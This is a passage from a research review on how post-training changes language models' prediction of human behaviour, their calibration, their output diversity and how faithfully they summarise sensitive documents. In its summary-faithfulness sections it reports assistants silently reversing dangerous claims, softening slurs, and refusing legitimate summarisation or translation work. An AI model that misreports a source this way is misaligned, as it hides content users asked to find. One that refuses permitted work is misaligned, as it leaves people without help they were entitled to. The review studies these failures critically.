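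The model text-davinci-003 scored low mainly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. It had learned the most common view among liberals and moderates but not how much they disagree. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group usually made their answers match that group's slightly better, but the gaps between groups remained.

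However, the measure favors vague models, which spread their probability across the answers. Suppose that respondents split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% over four answers. A model that gives the first answer 100% scores 0.67, while one that gives every answer 25% scores 0.83 without using any information about public opinion. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, matched every ideological group better than all the larger models did, which suggests that some of the base models' lead came from vagueness.

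Santurkar and colleagues also warn developers against simply maximising the match, because a model that perfectly represented some groups would repeat their racist views.

### Psych-201

Binz and colleagues studied behaviour rather than opinions. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants press E if a string of letters is an English word and R if it isn't. One participant pressed R for "seaplane". That response would be very unlikely based on knowledge of English alone, so a model that predicts people's behaviour has to allow for such mistakes.

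The researchers give the model everything the participant has seen and done so far, then take the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the participant's next response. This is the pretraining loss applied only to human choices. The base version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters had the lowest average loss, 1.557 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% per response.

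To compare an assistant with its base model, Binz and colleagues calculated Cohen's $d$ for each experiment and averaged the results:

$$d = \frac{\bar L_{\text{post}} - \bar L_{\text{base}}}{s},$$

where $\bar L$ is a model's mean loss and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The average was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images.

All three effects are smaller than 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. If the losses followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the instruction-tuned model exceeds one from the base model 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The figures for reasoning and vision training would be 54% and 52%.

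But the base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison, across three families of models. Some responses are also far harder to predict than others, which makes $s$ large and $d$ small. And an error that always goes in the same direction won't average out, even if a researcher simulates thousands of participants.

The gap has grown over successive generations of Qwen models. For instruction tuning, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap would have widened even if the assistants had not changed. Binz and colleagues also attribute the growth to changes in post-training, citing earlier work in which human-like reasoning errors disappeared from models with more post-training. That explanation is plausible, but they could not change the post-training while keeping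 the base model fixed, so they can't say how much each factor contributed.

In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that assistants were also less accurate than base models at predicting people's choices. Overconfidence alone would increase a model's loss without reducing its accuracy. Suppose that 60% of participants choose the left-hand option. A model that gives this option a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67 nats, and one that gives it 95% has a loss of 1.23, but both are right 60% of the time because both rank the same option first. Post-training had therefore also changed which response the models gave the highest probability.

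The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

They also put a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant gave details such as age, nationality and education. This made almost no difference to base models or assistants, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02, even in developmental experiments where age is known to matter. A description of a speaker may still change the style of a model's answers, but it didn't help the models predict what that person would do.

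The measured gap probably understates the full effect of post-training, for two reasons. First, the main results come from plain transcripts, and the assistants did even worse in the chat format people normally use. Second, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) points out that recent base models, such as Llama and Mistral, may have been exposed to other models' output in training, so they may not reflect only human text.

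### Repeated games, single choices and lotteries

Shapira and colleagues found a much larger difference in games where players meet repeatedly. They compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions by human players. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that shrinks with each round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether a product is good. The other games were a price negotiation and two games with a fixed table of payoffs, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

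For each decision, the researchers correlated the probabilities that a model gave to the possible moves with what people did. They left out pairs in which either model often failed to produce a valid move or neither predicted people well. The table shows which model in each remaining pair had the higher correlation. It also includes two further tests that involve no repeated play.

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
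|---|---|---|
| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with a payoff table | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with a payoff table | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the four repeated games, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. The 235 results are not independent, because many of the models belong to the same families and all were tested on the same human decisions. But base models won in all 23 families, often by a lot. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the median difference in correlation was 0.36 in bargaining and 0.43 in negotiation.

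The format of the prompt doesn't explain the result. Base models won five times as often as assistants when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format, which base models have never seen in training. Shapira and colleagues also varied the wording in the bargaining and negotiation games, for instance by asking the model to predict what a human would do or to play a selfish character. Base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings.

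Post-trained models did better than base models in one-shot games and lotteries, the reverse of the overall result in repeated games. Within the repeated games, post-trained models also did better on the first round of bargaining (61 to 32), but base models did better from the second round onwards (82 to 4). This is good evidence that post-training hadn't simply damaged the models, because general damage would have made them worse everywhere.

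Shapira and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing normative theories of how people should act from descriptive accounts of how they do act. In the bargaining game, a player should accept a small share if no better offer is likely, because it is better than nothing. But someone who has just received two insulting offers may reject a third out of spite. Raters reward assistants for sensible and fair answers, so training moves a model towards normative behaviour. This improves its predictions when people behave sensibly, as they more often do in a single simple choice, and worsens them once grudges and reputations build up.

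They support this by comparing choices with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In the one-shot games, people's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation was 0.41 for the post-trained models and 0.28 for the base models.

However, this explanation combines two different norms, game theory and raters' approval. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, whereas raters would presumably prefer an assistant that cooperates. The measurements show that post-trained models are closer to textbook game theory, but not that raters' approval is the cause. Training on correct solutions to problems could equally explain it. The players' opponents were language models, though the players weren't told this for certain, and people may hold grudges differently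 against each other.

### Asking for percentages

An assistant might know how people behave without behaving that way itself. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of this. It combines 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests, and tests 45 models on predicting how a group of people would answer.

Their score avoids rewarding vagueness. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ an equal share for every answer, it is essentially

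$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{\mathrm{TV}(P,U)}\right),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to make two distributions equal. A model that gives every answer the same probability scores about 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the assistants to state percentages, such as 30% for one option and 70% for another. Measured this way, large assistants did better than their base models. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 as an assistant. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Small assistants did badly. A 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored −21.4, far worse than guessing.

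Instruction tuning helped less as people disagreed more. Across 13 pairs of models, it added as much as 40 points on questions where nearly everybody gave the same answer, but it began to make predictions worse at a normalised entropy of about 0.8. For a yes-or-no question, that is a split of roughly 76% to 24%. Hu and colleagues estimate that instruction tuning gained 6.5 points directly, probably because the models followed the instructions better, and lost 1.7 points by making the predictions less spread out.

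This seems to contradict Psych-201 because the two tests measure different things. A pollster who needs percentages for a whole group will often get a better estimate by asking a large assistant for them than by using a base model. The base model does better when a psychologist wants a simulated participant, which has to produce one response after another as a person would. Extra reasoning before answering didn't help the assistants in *SimBench* either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower with it, at 39.5.

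### The loss of variety

People who simulate a crowd by sampling many answers also need the answers to differ. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how the variety of answers changes through the training of OLMo 3, whose developers published the model after every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, from school maths to story writing, and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning.

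They followed three lines of training from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The Think line learns to reason step by step before answering. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's supervised stage and learns to answer directly. RL-Zero skips the first two stages and applies reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored.

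| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost their diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. The Think line trained on about 2.3 million answers written by only two other models. When the Instruct line continued from that point with answers from more sources, it regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. In theory, reward training narrows a model's answers. This narrowing was mild in the RL-Zero models, but they were also much less reliable, solving 50–61% of school maths problems at the first attempt compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

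Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, compared with roughly 60% in maths and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Losing wrong answers helps a programmer, but someone simulating pupils needs them as data.

The loss was especially large on contested subjects. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics, the first stage of the Think line removed 78% of the diversity. In story writing, the finished model used a much wider range of words than the base model, but its stories were more alike in content. A judge model preferred the finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

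Switching off the Think models' reasoning made them less accurate but did not make their answers more varied, so the narrowing is in the trained network rather than the format of its answers.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that larger assistants wrote less varied stories than smaller ones, while larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time", and had another model label features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Asking the assistants to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories at once, increased variety but did not close the gap with the base models.

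Springer and colleagues think that the larger models fit a narrow set of training answers too well. In their experiments, the more closely a model matched the fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories became, and adding more of the same kind of data made this worse. They separate what an answer is about, $z$, from how it is written:

$$P^\star(y|x) = \int R^\star(z|x)\,Q^\star(y|x,z)\,dz.$$

Here $R^\star$ is how often each kind of content appears in the fine-tuning answers to prompt $x$, and $Q^\star$ is how those answers express that content. Developers want the model to learn $Q^\star$, but ordinary fine-tuning teaches it $R^\star$ as well.

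As a remedy, they put a short note about topic and content before each pretraining document. The model also sees such notes during fine-tuning but is not trained to predict them, so it should keep choosing content roughly as it did before. When it answers a user, it first writes a note and then a response to match. This closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity for a 2.5-billion-parameter model.

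The method suits stories better than replies to insults. In the cycling thread, a model trained this way might still plan to return the insult about as often as people do. A developer would then have to change what the model plans to say after all, or train it to write a polite reply even when it plans a hostile one.

### Statistical calibration

Assistants also tend to lose statistical calibration, as GPT-4 did. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) attributes this finding to work published in 2022 and 2023. It also found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive than the base version to how a question was phrased.

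In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) confirmed the loss of calibration in newer models. They grouped the models' answers on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, into ten bands of confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over these bands. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time when it is 90% confident, that band contributes a gap of 0.3. They also tested each assistant with and without the chat format to separate the format's effect from that of training.

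| Model | Accuracy, base and assistant in chat | Error, base | Error, assistant without chat format | Error, assistant in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% and 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% and 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% and 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% and 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% and 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
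| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% and 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every assistant was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Most of the loss in calibration came from the training, but the chat format added to it. The assistants were also 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer, on average, when it appeared as their own rather than the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues could therefore improve calibration without retraining by presenting a model's answer as the user's suggestion and then asking the model how likely it was to be right.

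In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly. In one Mistral lineage, the model was still fairly well calibrated after supervised fine-tuning, but much less so after DPO. This fits their theory that calibration comes from the pretraining loss, which supervised fine-tuning also uses but DPO does not.

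Supervised fine-tuning was also the stage where OLMo 3's Think line lost most of its variety. The experiments used different models, but they suggest that a model can give far less varied answers and still estimate its chances of being right reasonably well.

How developers test models also contributes to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

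Further training can undo much of the damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a confidence error of 0.195 after DPO and 0.024 after fine-tuning designed to restore calibration. A model fine-tuned for low calibration error alone learned to guess at random on four-option questions, which gave it almost perfect calibration but only 25% accuracy.

### How much of this comes from safety training

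All these comparisons are between a base model and a model that has been through some or all of post-training. Shapira and colleagues call a model "aligned" if it has had any training beyond predicting the next token. Such models have learned to follow instructions, solve problems, format their answers and refuse harmful requests, and any of these could change how well they predict people.

Several results suggest that safety training is not the main cause. In Psych-201, reasoning training reduced fidelity more than instruction tuning did, and vision training also reduced it, though neither reasoning nor vision training is meant to make a model harmless. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became badly calibrated on maths problems when they reasoned step by step, without any additional training. The models were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always right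 but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

When participants decide whether "seaplane" is a word or choose between two lotteries, practically no response is harmful, so safety training that removed only harmful responses would leave a model's predictions unchanged. Either something else in post-training makes models worse at predicting these responses, or safety training affects far more than it needs to.

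There are hints that assistants are especially poor at predicting people who behave badly. Even the best models in *SimBench* often did worse than guessing on questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracy theories. Hu and colleagues suspect that alignment stops models from simulating such people. But the models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with safety, and GPT-4.1 did very well on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. The five models in that analysis were all assistants, so the results don't show how their base models would have done.

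Claude Sonnet 4.5's prediction of a coin toss is a clearer case because it was skewed away from the harmful request, as safety training would favour. However, the comparison was with a base model and covered one artificial situation.

To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same post-training on one base model twice, once with the safety examples and once without, and test both versions on something like Psych-201. None of the studies of human behaviour described here did this, although researchers have made such a comparison for how models report sensitive text. Testing harmless and harmful behaviour separately would be especially useful, because if safety training only does what it is meant to do, the two versions should predict lottery choices equally well and differ mainly on insults, threats and lies.

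### Training a model to predict people

Post-training doesn't have to make a model less like people. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, introduced Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. The researchers wanted one model that could predict behaviour in many kinds of experiment, whereas most psychological theories cover only one kind.

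Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that were not part of its training. It predicted people's behavior better than it had before that training, with an average effect of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This gain is twice the size of the average decline from reasoning training, though the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

Centaur also reproduces some of the differences between people. In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one of two further choices, which may give a reward. Some participants work out how the steps are connected, while others repeat whatever was last rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical study of the model, notes that Centaur's simulated players fall into the same two clusters as real players, with a similar number in between.

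The improvement carries over less well to other kinds of questions. On *SimBench*, Centaur scored 8.5 and the ordinary assistant built on the same base model scored 16.6. Both did better than the base model, but the assistant gained most on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept more of the base model's ability to predict disagreement. Hu and colleagues hope somebody will combine the two.

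*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it, and could probably learn to predict any sufficiently regular data, even data unrelated to people. This is a serious objection to calling Centaur a theory of the mind, but it matters less to a teacher who wants to know which fractions pupils will get wrong.

Centaur shows that a developer can train a model after pretraining to reproduce human behavior faithfully. Its training rewarded it for matching what participants did, including their mistakes, and had no separate aim of making it helpful or harmless. It is harder to say whether one model could both answer users and predict them, but a developer can build a separate model for each job from the same pretrained model.

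## Whether assistants report sensitive text as it was written

A health visitor asks an assistant to summarize each of forty leaflets on infant sleep in one sentence, so that she can find any that give dangerous advice. One leaflet recommends putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, which raises the risk of sudden infant death. If the assistant writes that the leaflet recommends putting them on their backs, it misreports the leaflet by replacing the dangerous advice with safe advice, and she won't know to withdraw it.

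The assistant's task here is to report what the leaflet says rather than give advice. It can still disagree openly by adding a note that the leaflet is unsafe, or it can refuse. Either way, the health visitor knows which leaflet to check. If the assistant silently corrects the text, it hides the unsafe content she was looking for.

### One pair of documents

Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, built a dataset called FaithConflict to measure how often assistants do this. It contains 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template, which averages 264 words and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. In one pair, the "confirming" version contains the accepted claim that infants should sleep on their backs. The "opposing" version replaces it throughout with the claim that they should sleep on their stomachs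 and changes nothing else.

The models had to summarise each document in one sentence. A judge model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, then sorted the summaries into eight categories. The table illustrates the categories with invented summaries of the stomach-sleeping document.

| Category | Example | Counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | Yes |
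| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Editorial labelling | A study falsely concluded that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs. | No |
| Appended correction | A study confirmed that stomachs are safest. However, infants should sleep on their backs. | No |
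| Reframing | This appears to be a satirical text about infant sleep. | No |
| Refusal | I can't summarise this document. | No |
| Silent reversal | A large study confirmed that infants sleep most safely on their backs. | No |

The rubric is strict enough to count "according to the document" as hedging, although careful human writers often use the phrase. An appended correction differs from a disclaimer mainly in layout. If source faithfulness means either reporting a text as written or openly departing from it, then labels, corrections and refusals are at least open. Silently reversing what the text says is the clear violation, so the breakdown by category matters more than the total.

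The main measure is the gap between the two versions:

$$\text{FaithGap} = P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{confirming}) - P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{opposing}).$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized only the confirming version in 311 pairs and only the opposing version in 7. The gap is therefore (311 − 7)/940, or 32.3 percentage points.

### Which claims the models changed

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints from eight model families. Each summarised at least 94% of the confirming documents faithfully, so a general inability to summarise doesn't explain the failures on opposing documents. The gaps ranged from 3.8 points for a model without safety data or preference training to 32.3 points for Claude.

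Larger models usually had larger gaps than smaller ones in the same family. The gap for Llama 3.1 rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion. A larger model probably recognises more false claims as false. Zahraei and colleagues overstate the trend when they call it a reverse scaling law, since DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than any Llama 3.1 model they tested, had a gap of only 15.8 points. *FaithEval*, a test with 4,900 problems based on incomplete, contradictory or invented contexts, supports the weaker conclusion that larger models are not necessarily more faithful.

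The next table shows how often four of the models summarised opposing documents faithfully. Tulu 3 is a family of open assistants built on Llama 3.1, and the version tested had been through preference training.

| Topic of the opposing claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Tulu 3 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and science misinformation | 64.4% | 87.5% | 60.6% | 46.2% |
| Prejudice about social groups | 58.9% | 25.2% | 53.9% | 32.6% |
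| Harmless false facts | 73.1% | 73.1% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
| Mathematical errors | 86.7% | 64.3% | 69.9% | 81.1% |
| Subjective or contested claims | 97.4% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 94.1% |

The first two rows make up the safety topics, and nearly three-quarters of those documents are about prejudice. Across all 22 checkpoints, the gap averaged 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on mathematics and harmless facts, and −0.4 on subjective claims.

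Models sometimes change harmless claims and report offensive ones as written. Llama reported false health and science claims more faithfully than harmless ones such as that the Sun orbits the Earth. The 306 subjective documents include 102 historical and moral ones, one of which presents the Armenian genocide as exaggerated for political purposes. GPT-4o failed on only about eight of the 306, so it must have reported nearly all of the 102 as written. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model changes a claim only if it confidently believes the contrary. That fits most of the results, although GPT-4o presumably has a confident belief about the Armenian genocide.

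Models with similar gaps also failed in very different ways. On the safety topics, Claude refused 46.6% of the opposing documents and reversed 1.3%, while GPT-4o reversed 14.5% and Llama 27.5%. With Claude, the health visitor would face a nuisance much like over-refusal but would seldom get a false report.

### Where the gap appears in training

Checkpoints from each stage of post-training are public for Tulu 3 and OLMo 3. The table gives the checkpoints' gaps over all topics, in percentage points. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

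| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 (70B) | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 (32B) | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The change was greatest for the larger Tulu model on safety topics, where DPO mostly turned faithful summaries of opposing documents into silent reversals. Faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. Hedging was only 2.3% before DPO and rose to 4.9%, so DPO had little hedging to remove. This conflicts with Zahraei and colleagues' claim that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the change visible.

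Zahraei and colleagues' headline figure is that DPO multiplied the gap by up to 7.4, from 4.2 to 31.2 points. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, so the 31.2 points include the 4.2 that were already there. DPO itself added 27.0 points, or 6.4 times the earlier gap. For the larger OLMo model, the ratio was 2.0, so DPO added about as much as was already there. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Crediting the whole of the first gap to supervised fine-tuning also assumes that the base model had none, and they didn't measure a FaithGap for base models.

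They did compare a base model in another way. They sampled summaries from the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and scored each one under the earlier checkpoints:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\left[\ln P(y|x) - \ln P(y)\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the document and $|y|$ is the length of summary $y$ in tokens. The score is high if the document makes the summary much more probable. At every stage, faithful summaries usually outscored unfaithful ones. On safety topics, however, they did so less often in the finished model than in the base model, with the lowest point after DPO. On the other topics, the finished model favoured faithful summaries more than the base model did.

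The task also affects which training stage appears to cause the gap. In another test, the models had to choose whether a document supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The two Tulu models already had gaps of 28.2 and 34.1 points before DPO, which added only about 3 points to each. The larger OLMo model's gap rose from 3.7 to 22.8 points with DPO. So DPO caused most of the gap in the Tulu models' summaries, but these models already tended to confuse what a document supports with what is true.

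### Training with and without safety data

None of these stages consists only of safety training. Zahraei and colleagues therefore put the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model through Tulu's supervised fine-tuning and DPO twice, once with all the data and once without the safety data. They identified the safety data with a classifier that detected refusals, warnings and softened content in the training responses. They repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same. The safety score in the table is an average over standard tests, and the other figures are gaps in percentage points.

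| Training | Safety topics | Mathematics and facts | Subjective | All | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 88.2 |
| Fine-tuning, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 | 49.6 |
| Then DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 | 80.1 |
| Then DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 48.4 |

In Zahraei and colleagues' table, the safety data accounts for 7.5 of the final 40.4 points on safety topics, a little under a fifth. The other 32.9 points appeared without it. These figures are hard to reconcile with their claim that safety supervision is a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics.

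The estimate should arguably be higher. Without safety data, the gap on mathematics and facts grew by 4.2 points. If whatever caused that growth also affected the safety topics, the safety data was offsetting it there, and its real contribution was 7.5 + 4.2 = 11.7 points, or 29% of the gap. But the 4.2 points may only be variation between training runs, in which case the 7.5 is uncertain too. The filter also can't have removed every trace of safety training. The people or models that ranked the remaining answers may have favoured cautious ones, and Kissane and colleagues found that base models already refuse some requests.

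Ordinary instruction tuning could explain part of what remains. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes models' weaker reliance on users' text after tuning to training examples that can be answered without that text. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), instruction-tuned models from three families rejected a terse false statement more often than their base models did. But when the falsehood came in a coherent passage with supporting evidence, both kinds of model followed it 88–100% of the time. FaithConflict's documents are also coherent passages, so ordinary instruction tuning alone should not produce a 33-point gap.

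### Why preference training might cause it

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalizes summaries much more for spreading a harmful claim than for misreporting their source. If raters reject a faithful summary of a harmful claim but hardly mind an inaccurate one, a model trained on their ratings learns to change the claim.

Zahraei and colleagues tested this by scoring pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses with Tulu's reward model, and the result went against the simple version of the idea. The reward model preferred the faithful response in 78.6% of pairs on safety topics and 97.4% on subjective ones. They point out that the preference is weaker where the gap is larger. But it was just as weak on mathematics and facts (78.0%), where the gap is much smaller. On harmless false facts, the reward model preferred the faithful response in only 23.1% of pairs, yet the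 finished 8-billion-parameter Tulu model reported 67.3% of those claims faithfully. On prejudice, the reward model preferred the faithful response in most pairs, yet the finished model reported only 50.0% of claims faithfully.

Those responses came from templates. When models wrote the summaries, the reward model slightly favored the unfaithful ones on safety topics, but the preference was not significant.

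Zahraei and colleagues got clearer evidence by repeating Tulu's DPO stage with 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The retrained model's gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the original. This shows that preference training can reduce the problem as well as cause it. They didn't check whether the retrained model was still safe.

### Softened slurs

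A model can also keep the claim and change the tone. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 web sentences containing slurs, slang and similar expressions, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one three times, without instructions about tone. In one sentence, the writer greets someone with an anti-gay slur, and two of the three paraphrases replace the slur with "individual".

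Ten linguists labelled a sample without knowing which sentences were paraphrases. After paraphrasing, 15.6% of the taboo sentences were still taboo and 37.9% of the derogatory ones were still derogatory. Noisy labels inevitably cause some movement towards the middle, but they should move sentences up as often as down, and a statistical test ruled out equal movement in both directions. The model openly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests.

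Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to alignment training. They tested only one finished assistant, so they can't separate the effect of safety training from that of a general habit of writing politely. A paraphrase also has to change some words. Still, a moderator who is given such a paraphrase of the cycling thread would not learn that anyone had been abusive.

### How far the evidence holds

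The FaithConflict documents are unusual because they present absurd or hateful claims as the findings of a large study but contain no data. When Claude had to reason before summarising, it often described the opposing documents as fabricated. This was accurate, but the judge counted it as unfaithful. Only 42.4% of its summaries of confirming documents counted as faithful in that condition, so it evidently treated the template, as well as the claims, as a sign of fabrication.

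Zahraei and colleagues also tested seven models on 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. The judge rated 37–46% of the direct summaries unfaithful, but about two-thirds of those were hedged with phrases such as "the author claims that", which are acceptable in a summary of a Reddit post. Across runs with and without reasoning, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed a claim. This suggests that silent reversal is rare for informal health posts. Documents that look official, such as leaflets, reports and medical records, are more worrying.

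Relying on a single judge is also a weakness. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that model judges tend to trust their own knowledge over a reference answer that contradicts it, and *Task Matters* (2025) raises the same concern. Five people checked 100 of the judge's labels, and their majority agreed with it every time on whether a summary was faithful, though all 100 summaries came from one model. Before DPO, the judge accepted 90.9% of the larger Tulu model's summaries of opposing safety documents, so it can't have been routinely rejecting faithful reports of false claims. Its errors are therefore unlikely to explain the later fall to 36.3%.

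The strict rubric doesn't explain the whole gap either. In the test with three fixed choices, the models were instructed to ignore their own knowledge, yet the average gap on safety topics was still 33.0 points across 19 open models. A model that denies that the stomach-sleeping document supports stomach sleeping is wrong about the document, however the judge treats hedging.

A reader may want dangerous falsehoods corrected, but models can fail to do this. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took medical questions with summaries or full texts of the relevant clinical trials and replaced the real treatment with a nonsense word, another medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. The nine models they tested mostly answered as if the evidence were sound, with no caveat. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, each model's share of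 "uncertain" answers rose by less than 13 percentage points on average.

These models followed the false sources, although FaithConflict's results might suggest they would override them. This may be because the trial reports had realistic methods and numbers and didn't repeat familiar myths. Mo and colleagues leave open when faithfulness should give way to safety. Their results show that safety training sometimes leads models to misreport dangerous sources but doesn't reliably protect readers from them.

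### Whether a disclaimer is enough

An explicit disclaimer would solve both problems. The health visitor would learn that the leaflet recommends stomach sleeping and that this is dangerous. A doctor would learn that a trial report favours mustard gas and that something must be wrong with the report. Some models already add one. Gemma 3 27B added a separate disclaimer to 24.4% of its summaries of opposing safety documents.

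A badly worded instruction can remove this behaviour. Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement. The share of opposing documents that GPT-4o summarised faithfully rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, so it was already able to report most of the claims. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the share fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, because the instruction also banned its disclaimers. It might work better to tell models to report the claim and put any objection in a separate note, which the original request for a single sentence left little room for.

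Disclaimers don't suit every task. A program that copies one field from each medical record into a database may drop the disclaimer. If a document explains how to culture a pathogen, a faithful summary could itself be dangerous, so an open refusal is better. But refusals can cause problems too. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested translating foreign-language posts before checking them for abuse, and found that safety-tuned models sometimes refused to translate the abusive ones. Fine-tuning a model for translation reduced refusals in every language tested.
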